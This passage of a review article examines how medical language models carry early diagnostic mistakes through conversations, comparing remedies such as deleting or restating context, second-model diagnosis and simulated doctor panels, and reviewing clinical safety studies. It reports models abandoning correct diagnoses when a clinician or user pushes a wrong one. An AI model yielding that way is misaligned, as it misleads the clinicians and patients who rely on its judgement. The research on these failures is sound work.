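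The two rates come from different runs, and mostly from different kinds of cases. A model that picked wrongly was probably facing a harder case, and that difficulty might have made it easier or harder to persuade, whatever the clinician said. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem in their third version by offering a right or a wrong answer after the model had abstained in the same way. GPT-5.2 did very well in that version, but it had not given a diagnosis, so it had none to defend and there was no wrong one to correct.

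A fair test would combine the two designs. For each case, researchers could write the right diagnosis into the model's earlier answer in half of the runs and a plausible wrong one in the other half, then have the same clinician argue for the alternative with equal confidence. A neutral request to reconsider would show how often the model changes its answer without any suggestion, which Claude Sonnet 4 did often enough to matter. The model should answer in its own words, and the results should include the tests and treatments it then recommends, since a model can keep the right diagnosis on its list and still repeat a dangerous next step.

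Judging a model by the two rates also requires a realistic value of r. Of 92 clinicians' lists that Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o, 25 lacked both the right diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. This gives only a rough idea of r. Clinicians and models will often agree on easy cases, so clinicians are probably right less often when they disagree with a model than they are overall.

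## Which remedies have been tested?

Telling a language model to ignore an earlier mistake rarely works, but deleting the mistake from its input usually does. Most of the evidence for this comes from math, programming and general-knowledge questions. In medicine, researchers have tried larger changes, such as having a second model make the final diagnosis or having a panel of simulated doctors do the work-up. Some of these changes raised accuracy a great deal, but we can't tell from the studies how much of the gain came from stopping early errors from spreading.

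### Repeating the facts

The simplest remedy is to keep the whole conversation and repeat the facts. Laban and colleagues tested two versions of this on four of their tasks in which the user gives one fact per message. In the first, the user restated every fact in a final message, and the model got one more attempt. In the second, every message repeated all the earlier facts before adding a new one.

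| Average score | All facts in one list | One fact per message | Facts restated at the end | Facts restated every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |

Restating the facts at the end recovered about half of the loss, though the extra attempt may explain part of the gain. Restating them every turn recovered 19% of the loss for GPT-4o and 34% for GPT-4o-mini. Even with every fact in the last message, the models scored 14 and 18 points lower than with the single list, presumably because their failed attempts were still in the conversation.

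Laban and colleagues call the final restatement unrealistic because nobody knows in advance which message will be a user's last. This matters less in a staged clinical case, where the request for the final diagnosis comes at a known point and the software could include all the findings in it.

One suggested remedy for a conversation that has already gone wrong is to ask the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then take the result to a new conversation. Models' scores when they received the facts in a single list suggest that this could work well. But that list contained only the user's facts, and a summary written by the model may also include its mistakes.

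### Two summaries of one case

Suppose that in the chest-pain case the heart tracing and blood test come back normal, but nobody has ordered a CT scan yet. The software now replaces the conversation with a summary and asks what to do next. Here are two invented summaries:

| Findings only | Mistake passed on |
|---|---|
| Man, 58. Sudden, severe chest pain spreading to the back. Blood pressure differs between the arms. Normal heart tracing. Normal blood test for heart-muscle damage. | Man, 58, with a suspected heart attack. Severe chest pain. First heart tracing and blood test normal. |

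The findings in the summary on the right are all true, but it omits the two details that point to the aorta, perhaps because they didn't fit a heart attack. A model that starts a fresh conversation from this summary can't recover those details and may well repeat the heart tests. A model given the summary on the left is as likely to consider a dissection as if it had never suggested a heart attack.

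Outside medicine, *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) measured how much this difference matters. In its method, AC3, a second model reads only the user's messages and writes a description of what the user wants. It then checks the assistant's earlier work against that description. If it finds a problem, the software replaces the conversation with the description and a restatement of the work that passed.

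On programming tasks from Laban's test, this remedy raised accuracy from 15.8% to 64.4%. The researchers had selected difficult conversations, so the gain would be smaller on ordinary ones. When the second model could also see the assistant's replies as it wrote its description, accuracy on two of three tasks fell below the level with no remedy. Telling it to ignore those replies did not solve the problem.

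Deleting every assistant reply worked even better than AC3 on three of the four kinds of task, because the user's messages in those tasks contain everything the model needs. In a test where models operate software, accuracy fell to zero after the same deletion, because only the assistant's side of the conversation held the results of its actions.

A staged vignette is more like the programming tasks, since the findings arrive in the user's messages. But a question such as "How would you treat this?" makes no sense once the diagnosis has been deleted. Deletion also removes useful content. When the AC3 researchers planted correct facts in the assistant's replies, most of them were lost in the rebuild. GPT-5's nine-point loss in the Reddit threads also suggests that a model's answers can be worth keeping.

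Huang and colleagues replaced earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, a compromise between keeping the replies and deleting them. In the chest-pain case, though, such a summary would remove the argument for the wrong diagnosis but would probably still name that diagnosis, a heart attack.

### Asking the model to disregard a claim

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, compared instructions with deletion more directly. A simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer to a factual question and then withdrew the claim. The experiment covered 14 combinations of seven fairly small open models and two question sets. A remedy succeeded if it brought the model's answers and confidence almost exactly back to where they were without the false claim.

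| What happens after the false claim | Combinations restored |
|---|---|
| The user retracts it, a system message says to ignore it, or the model checks its own answer | 2 to 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| A reconstruction of the factual task replaces it | 12 of 14 |
| The software deletes it | 14 of 14 |

Deleting the claim was almost guaranteed to give a perfect result, because it leaves nearly the same prompt as one that never contained the claim. The poor result for instructions is more informative, although a model could fail the strict standard and still choose the right answer.

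Shnaidman also raised average accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9% by adding trusted evidence without deleting the false claims. This evidence came from the answer key, so it was about as decisive as a CT scan showing a torn aorta. Doctors usually have to work with weaker findings, and the test provides little evidence about whether those would help as much.

*ERGO* (2025) uses the uncertainty of the model's predictions to decide when to restart a conversation. If this uncertainty rises by more than a set amount, the software has the model rewrite the user's messages as a single prompt and starts again from there. A model that is confidently wrong might never trigger a restart, and confident errors are more dangerous in diagnosis than uncertain ones.

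### Handing the record to a second model

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026) tested splitting the work between two models as a way to protect the diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini played the patients in 1,273 MedQA cases. Each patient described the case and then talked with the tested model for three rounds. Biased patients believed a tempting wrong answer and stressed whatever supported it. They still mentioned the contrary findings, but with less emphasis. After the consultation, a model read the whole record and chose one of four answers.

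In the table, the "broad prompt" told the interviewing model to consider all relevant medical aspects before responding. In the last column, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini read the record and made the diagnosis.

| Interviewing model (accuracy, %) | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Biased patient, broad prompt | Biased patient, o1-mini decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 72.8 |
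| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 54.0 | 67.3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 64.0 | 25.0 | 29.6 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 39.8 | 65.8 |

The broad prompt improved every model's accuracy, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. A prompt warning about patient bias changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +7.8 points, and one telling the model to separate facts from opinions step by step made four of the six models worse. Lowering the temperature didn't help consistently either, and it lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's accuracy by another 13.3 points.

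Having o1-mini make the diagnosis raised accuracy by 10 to 39 points for every interviewing model except GPT-4o. The researchers credit the separation of conversation from diagnosis, but their comparison didn't test that. In the single-model runs, the diagnosis also came after the consultation, from the complete record and by the same procedure. Only the diagnosing model changed, and o1-mini was better at these questions. When o1-mini also interviewed the patients, it scored 87.2% with neutral patients and 85.1% with biased ones, which no pairing matched.

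Those figures are weak evidence that mistakes spread through the record. A biased patient lowered o1-mini's score by 2.1 points when o1-mini did the interviewing, but by 5.5 to 14.8 points when another model did. The same program played the patients, so the extra loss must come from how the other models handled the conversation. They may have agreed with the patient in replies that o1-mini then read, or asked questions that let the patient repeat the wrong idea. Removing the interviewer's replies from the record, as AC3 does when it writes its description, would help distinguish between these explanations.

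The simulated patients held on to their self-diagnosis throughout, so the losses are probably larger than with most real patients.

### A panel that challenges the leading diagnosis

Microsoft's approach changes how the model conducts the whole work-up. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test. A model or a doctor starts with a few sentences about the patient, then can ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis whenever they are ready. A second model holds the case file and reveals only what they request. If they order a test that the published case doesn't include, the second model makes up a plausible result, so that a missing result doesn't reveal that the request was off track.

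The researchers also built an orchestrator called MAI-DxO, software that has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks the tests that best distinguish between them. A third, "Dr. Challenger", looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

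| Who diagnoses | Accuracy | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 general physicians (newest 56 cases only) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 as a panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Costs include $300 per physician visit plus the price of the tests at a large US health system. The doctors worked without search engines or colleagues on cases from many specialties, so they scored lower than a hospital would.

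The panel helped o3 mainly by lowering the cost of testing. With no budget limit, it raised o3's accuracy by 3.3 points, or about ten of the 304 cases, which was not statistically significant. Weaker models gained more, and the average improvement across models was 11 points.

Nori and colleagues read cases where the panel and o3 alone disagreed. They report that the panel often looked for contrary evidence, while o3 seemed to anchor on its first impression. In their main example, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Alone, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, spent $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitizer, confirmed the answer with a blood test, and spent $795.

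The panel considered poisoning in the very first round, so this good result doesn't show it correcting an early mistake. The credit also goes to the doctor who keeps the list of diagnoses, not to Dr. Challenger. The five versions that Nori and colleagues compare differ in budget, access to tests and number of panels. None removes only the challenger, so the study doesn't isolate the challenger's effect on error propagation. Researchers could measure that effect by planting the same wrong leading diagnosis in two panels, one with a challenger and one without, and counting how often each panel abandons it.

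### Training a model to run the work-up

In *DxDirector*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained similar skills into the model itself. Their small model, DxDirector-7B, starts from a vague complaint, determines what information is needed at each step, and requests a doctor's help only for things it can't do, such as an examination or a blood test. GPT-4o played the doctor in most of the evaluation.

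| Cases | DxDirector-7B | Commercial model for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 22,901 rare-disease cases | 36.2% | 33.0% (o3-mini) |
| 344 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 38.4% | 30.8% (GPT-4o) |
| 1,500 cases from many hospital departments | 63.5% | 47.3% (DeepSeek-R1) |

DxDirector-7B also asked for help less often, making about three requests per case, while the commercial models made four to eight and other medical models nearly ten. Xu and colleagues measure cost by this count, so it can't be compared with Microsoft's dollar figures.

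The accuracy figures should be read with some caution. The rare-disease cases come from articles in PubMed Central, a public archive. DxDirector-7B's training included millions of papers from the same archive, so it may have already seen some of the cases. The comparison also leaves out the full o3 model, which in Microsoft's test scored 78.6% on cases from the same journal series, though under different rules.

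DxDirector-7B's training is more relevant to error propagation. After learning from worked examples, the model proposed several possible next questions from the same point in a case. The researchers rewarded questions that led to a correct final answer, preferring those that needed less help from a doctor. The model therefore learned partly from the consequences of its own choices, not only by copying a perfect work-up. But the main results compare it with models that differ in size, training and prompts, so they don't show whether this stage of training made it better at correcting an early mistake.

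Xu and colleagues ran an experiment whose method could measure how often a false step changes the final diagnosis and how often the model corrects it. They took 1,500 cases that every model had diagnosed correctly and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite randomly chosen steps to include false information and lead to a wrong diagnosis. They used the altered cases only to test whether another program could identify who was to blame, the model or the doctor.

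### Practice with the model's own mistakes

*ASCENT* calls for "rollout-aware training", and one method for this is DAgger. The learner acts on its own, and an expert then labels the right move in every situation it reaches, including those that follow a mistake. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies DAgger to document search, where, as in *ASCENT*, the labels take little effort to obtain because the answer key already supplies them.

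*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes instead of supplying example answers. Training simulates entire conversations, so each reply becomes part of what the model reads next. The model earns a reward for a correct answer, and a separate reward teaches it to decline to answer when it should. This targets both the early guess and later reliance on it, but in general rather than clinical conversations.

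*Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) trained a model to choose which piece of evidence to request next. The model was more accurate than comparable systems and needed fewer steps. The test covered only a few abdominal diseases, and the gain could come from choosing better evidence rather than from handling earlier mistakes better.

### Letting the model decline to answer

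If a model doesn't answer early, it can't build on an early wrong diagnosis. In MINT, asking the question last prevented early answers without relying on the model to judge whether it had enough information. In a real consultation the question usually comes first, so the model has to make that judgment.

Models differ widely in how well they judge when they have enough evidence to diagnose. In the psychiatric cases of *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), some models diagnosed too early and others kept abstaining after they had enough evidence. MedGemma-27B diagnosed too early in these cases, but in MINT it was one of the models that waited longest before answering. So a developer can't assume that a model that is cautious with one kind of case will be cautious with another.

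The length of the history matters too. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about facts that the patient's records never mention, so the right response was always that the information was insufficient. The models gave an answer anyway in 9% to 30% of cases with the full history, and in 1% to 12% with only the last visit. A structured timeline of the patient's history led to even more unfounded answers than the full text, so organizing the information doesn't necessarily reduce them. However, a model given only the last visit can't answer questions about earlier ones.

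Allowing models to abstain also does little to protect a correct diagnosis from bad advice. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the complete MINT cases, asked for a free-text diagnosis, and then presented a wrong one as someone else's opinion. The models could abstain both before and after the advice. On the MedQA cases, average accuracy was 51.5% after advice attributed to medically untrained neighbors and 29.8% after the same advice attributed to experienced clinicians. When models gave up a correct diagnosis, they switched to a wrong one more often than they abstained.

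Abstaining could be more useful if the model also gave a next step. Yang and Wu (2026) tested this in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* with 50 synthetic patients, each at four levels of evidence (200 situations in total). In one version, the model Qwen 3.8 27B could only diagnose or abstain. In the other, it could diagnose, ask for one more finding, or pass the case to a clinician.

| With only "diagnose" or "abstain" | Situations | After adding "ask" and "pass to a clinician" |
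|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 14 became a correct diagnosis or went to a clinician |
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 43 no longer ended in a correct diagnosis |
| Abstained | 63 | 15 became a correct diagnosis |

Overall, correct diagnoses fell from 52.5% of the situations to 39%, while wrong ones barely changed. Part of the drop occurred because the model asked for more evidence in half of the situations where it already had all of it. Choosing which finding to ask for didn't clearly help either. The model was right in 43.8% of cases after a finding it had chosen and 38.1% after a random one, a difference that could be due to chance.

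The published totals also imply that only one of the 14 wrong diagnoses in the first row became correct. The other 13 cases went to a clinician, so whether those patients would have benefited depends on what the clinician did next.

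## What is known about safety with real patients and clinicians?

Studies of language models in working clinics have found some potentially harmful advice but no injured patients. The studies were too small to rule out rare injuries, and none tested whether a model's early mistake caused its later ones. The best evidence that mistakes spread comes from a trial with written cases, where researchers planted errors in a chatbot's advice and doctors with access to it reasoned worse.

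### Wrong answers, wrong actions and harm

In the chest-pain case, the model's diagnosis of a heart attack is a wrong answer, prescribing blood thinners because of it is a wrong action, and a fatal bleed is harm. A wrong answer often leads to no wrong action because the doctor looks at the CT scan and ignores the model, and a wrong action may do no lasting damage if someone notices in time. Harm is therefore much rarer than wrong answers, so a study needs far more patients to measure it. Experiments with vignettes measure only answers, since there is no patient to treat.

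### A chatbot interview before the appointment

Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) has interviewed real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report on 98 adults who chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent appointment and then saw a doctor. AMIE ended each chat with a list of possible diagnoses, and the clinic sent the transcript and a summary to the doctor.

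During the chat, AMIE keeps a running record of the patient's findings, its working diagnoses and the information still missing. This record works much like a history of the model's own answers, because the diagnoses in it influence AMIE's next questions. Before giving its assessment, AMIE summarizes its understanding and asks the patient to correct it. This step may catch factual errors, though few patients could recognize a wrong diagnosis.

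A physician watched every chat live and had instructions to stop it if there was a risk of harm or if the patient became very distressed or asked to stop. Nobody stopped any of the 100 completed chats (two of those patients then missed their appointments). The supervising physician added something on three occasions, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives a higher count of up to six chats with corrections or additions.

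Zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The patients were also at fairly low risk, because the study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone the clinic's staff had judged to need emergency care, which would have ruled out the man with chest pain. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which probably discouraged them from pressing the kind of wrong suggestions that mislead models in experiments. The supervisor corrected any errors with the patient after each chat, so the study can't show what happens when a mistake goes uncorrected.

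AMIE's list of possible diagnoses contained the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases (90%), and its first choice was right in 55 (56%). These results aren't comparable with the failure rates above 80% that Rao and colleagues found on the differential, because they marked answers much more strictly.

The 90% may be too high, though. Reviewers who didn't know what AMIE had suggested took the final diagnosis from each patient's chart eight weeks later, but many of the doctors who wrote those charts had seen AMIE's list. Of 44 survey responses from doctors who had been able to read AMIE's material, 57% reported that it had definitely or probably changed what the doctor did at the appointment. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis. If AMIE suggested a plausible wrong diagnosis in one of those cases and the doctor accepted it, the error would count as a correct answer. AMIE's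 accuracy was somewhat higher in those 52 cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, although those 52 may have been easier.

Physicians who didn't know the source of each treatment plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe as the doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. AMIE's plans stayed in the research files, so they couldn't affect anyone's care.

### Chats that ended with the wrong diagnosis

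Brodeur and colleagues also logged AMIE's working diagnoses at every turn, which makes it possible to follow an early error through a real consultation. In the 55 chats where AMIE's first choice was right at the end, its diagnoses were already much more accurate at the first turn than in the other 43, and they improved as the chat went on. In the other 43, accuracy was about the same at the end as at the start. AMIE's stated confidence rose in both groups. The researchers note that doctors show the same pattern and that it probably reflects premature closure.

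Sorting chats by how they ended would produce much of this pattern anyway. Suppose a model's leading diagnosis is right at the start of 50 chats out of 100, and that it later corrects 10 wrong diagnoses and loses 4 right ones:

| | Chats | Right at the start | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended right | 56 | 46 (82%) | 56 (100%) |
| Ended wrong | 44 | 4 (9%) | 0 |

The chats that ended right seem to improve and the others don't, even though this invented model corrected a fifth of its early mistakes, because every correction moves a chat into the top row with those that ended right. Brodeur and colleagues used less strict measures for each turn, such as whether the right diagnosis was among the first three. Accuracy in their 43 chats therefore didn't have to end at zero, but sorting chats by how they ended still favors the same result.

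The label "unsuccessful" is also harsh. In 33 of those 43 chats, AMIE's final list included the right diagnosis, but not in first place. In some of the other 10, a diagnosis may have been impossible without an examination or a test.

AMIE was no less certain in the unsuccessful chats than in the successful ones, so a doctor reading the transcript could not tell from its confidence that a chat was going wrong.

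### Three visits with patient actors

An early mistake has more time to do damage when treatment continues over several visits. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of AMIE on 100 scenarios of three visits each. AMIE and 21 primary care doctors did the same scenarios by text chat, with actors playing the patients. AMIE kept its patient summary, differential diagnosis and management plan between visits, so a mistake from the first visit could still be in its input at the third.

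Specialists rated each plan without knowing who had written it. The table gives the percentage they judged appropriate:

| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, whole plan | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Doctors, whole plan | 72 | 80 | 81 |
| AMIE, treatments | 87 | 90 | 94 |
| Doctors, treatments | 66 | 62 | 71 |

AMIE's scores rose slightly from visit to visit, whereas they should have fallen if its mistakes had been compounding. Its treatments fell short in 13 of the 100 scenarios at the first visit and in 6 at the third. So at least 7 of those 13 shortfalls must have been corrected by the third visit, even though AMIE carried its earlier plan forward.

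Some of that recovery may be due to the scenarios, as with other scripted cases. Each new visit brought updates on symptoms, test results and the response to treatment. The research team wrote the scenarios in advance, so a poor treatment at the first visit presumably didn't worsen the actor's condition at the second, though it might worsen a real patient's. AMIE's design may also make old mistakes less likely to persist. At each planning step, it retrieves clinical guidelines, drafts four plans and merges them, rather than simply extending the previous plan.

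To measure how much the earlier plans mattered, the researchers would have had to repeat the later visits with those plans removed or replaced. Liévin and colleagues mention that AMIE's written reasoning may contain hidden errors, but they leave counting them to future work.

The comparison with doctors also needs some caution. The doctors came from Canada and India but worked from British guidelines, and they had to type their consultations. But they had only a day or two between visits meant to be weeks or months apart, which made it easier to remember the patient. On a separate test of medication knowledge, AMIE got just 57.9% of the harder questions right when it could look up drug information, compared with 47.8% for doctors. Liévin and colleagues say that AMIE isn't ready for clinical care.

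### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi have used a language model during ordinary consultations. Most of them are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently but aren't physicians. After entering their notes, they could press a button to send them to GPT-4o, which returned comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. They could then change the notes or ignore the advice.

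In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. The panel judged the model's diagnostic reasoning strong in 83% and partial or incomplete in 15%. In one of the latter, the model discussed sinusitis in a five-year-old who had been snoring for a month, but not enlarged adenoids. Another 1.6% had major gaps or misleading information. In one of these, the model failed to suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. Two responses were irrelevant.

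The model usually reviewed a clinician's entry in a single step and didn't build on answers of its own. These results therefore say little about own-answer history, but they do show how mistakes can pass between a clinician and a model. The panel compared the notes before and after the advice:

| | Consultations | What happened in the final notes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety risk in the clinician's first notes | 547 | The model's advice removed or reduced it in 118 (22%) |
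| Potentially harmful advice from the model | 115 | The notes fully or partly reflected it in 67 (58%) |

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice, but the two percentages measure different kinds of behavior. When the researchers audited the advice that the panel had flagged as a major concern, they found that most of it involved omissions. In some cases, the model had endorsed a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who did nothing after receiving such advice would seem to have adopted it, whereas following helpful advice meant rewriting the notes. The advice led to no changes in 62% of all consultations.

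The advice reduced risk in 118 consultations and added risk in at most 67. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of those 118 problems the clinicians would have noticed by themselves.

When GPT-4o endorses a clinician's mistake, it still fails as a second opinion, and the error may have propagated from the clinician to the model. Researchers could test this by sending GPT-4o the same notes without the clinician's diagnosis and treatment. If the model then avoided the mistake, the clinician's entry was probably the cause.

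Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice. That is reassuring, but even if the reviews caught every case of harm, zero cases among the 67 consultations that reflected harmful advice is compatible with a true rate of about 4%.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Patients who consult a chatbot at home have no clinician to check the answer. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested this in a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant received one of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. They had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or going to the emergency department. One group used a chatbot, and the control group used any other method they chose, such as an online search. The models, which are all now old, were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command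 R+, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026).

The people with a chatbot did not make better decisions than the control group, although the same models did well on standard medical tests. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes three ways in which the exchange failed:

- People often didn't know what information the model needed.
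- Small differences in how they worded a question led to very different answers.
- The replies mixed good and bad advice, and people had trouble telling them apart.

Models also missed decisive facts in the simulated consultations. A better model may still miss such facts with real users unless it also gets better at asking questions.

The participants weren't ill and only had to state what they would do, so the trial measured intended actions, not harm. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, it gives good evidence about the overall effect of having a chatbot. But it can't show whether an early wrong suggestion misdirected the rest of a conversation. For example, a person told that a headache is probably a hangover might stop mentioning a stiff neck, and comparing the groups' average results wouldn't reveal this.

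### When the doctor's errors and the model's add up

A doctor and a model can catch each other's mistakes, and this works best if they make different ones. Suppose each is wrong in 20 of 100 cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 4 cases. Now suppose the model is given the doctor's diagnosis first and repeats half of the doctor's mistakes. It copies 10 and gets 2 of the other 10 wrong by itself, so it misses 12 of the doctor's mistakes instead of 4.

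A model's errors can also affect doctors' reasoning. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. For one of the two groups, the researchers had inserted serious clinical errors into the model's suggestions. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

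The trial used the same method as studies that planted mistakes in a model's history, except that here a person read the mistakes. Participants were randomly assigned to see the errors, so the errors must have caused the lower scores. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, so the average effect includes people who never read the faulty advice, and it was probably larger among those who did. The trial doesn't measure how often this happens in practice, because GPT-4o by itself makes fewer serious errors than the researchers planted, or at least different ones.

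AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that familiar biases may produce new kinds of error when doctors work with AI. It also points out that people remember information better if they produce it themselves, so doctors may recall less about a patient when software writes the notes. The same could apply to a doctor who reads AMIE's interview instead of taking the medical history. A doctor who remembers fewer details is less likely to notice one that doesn't fit the diagnosis. Some of the physicians supervising AMIE were also concerned about relying on it too much and anchoring on its suggestions.

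### What trials would need to measure harm

Of these five studies, only the two with real patients could have found any harm:

| Study | Wrong answers | Wrong actions | Harm to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues, clinic in Boston | Diagnoses and plans | Only doctors' own reports of what changed | Safety stops during the chat; no comparison of health outcomes |
| Liévin and colleagues, three visits | Diagnoses and plans | No | No, the patients were actors |
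| Agweyu and colleagues, clinics in Kenya | Advice | Changes to the clinician's notes | Follow-up reviews, without a comparison group |
| Bean and colleagues, members of the public | Possible conditions named | Intended next step | No, the scenarios were invented |
| Trial with planted errors | Doctors' reasoning | No | No, the cases were invented |

Larger trials have begun. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* mentions an ongoing nationwide randomized study with Included Health, a US healthcare company, and Agweyu and colleagues report that a controlled trial is under way in Kenya. Measuring harm requires many patients. If 1% of patients suffered a serious injury with usual care and 2% with a chatbot, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

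Even a trial of that size would compare a chatbot with usual care, so it might not show whether an increase in injuries came from an early mistake that spread or from poor medical knowledge, missing facts or doctors who trusted the model too much. Researchers can't ethically plant a wrong diagnosis in a sick person's consultation to see whether it spreads, but they could store the model's working diagnoses at every turn, as the Boston study did, and find where a harmful mistake first appeared. They could then replay the conversation from that point without the mistake to see whether the model still reached the same wrong conclusion, although the patient's recorded answers would still reflect the questions that the mistake had prompted.
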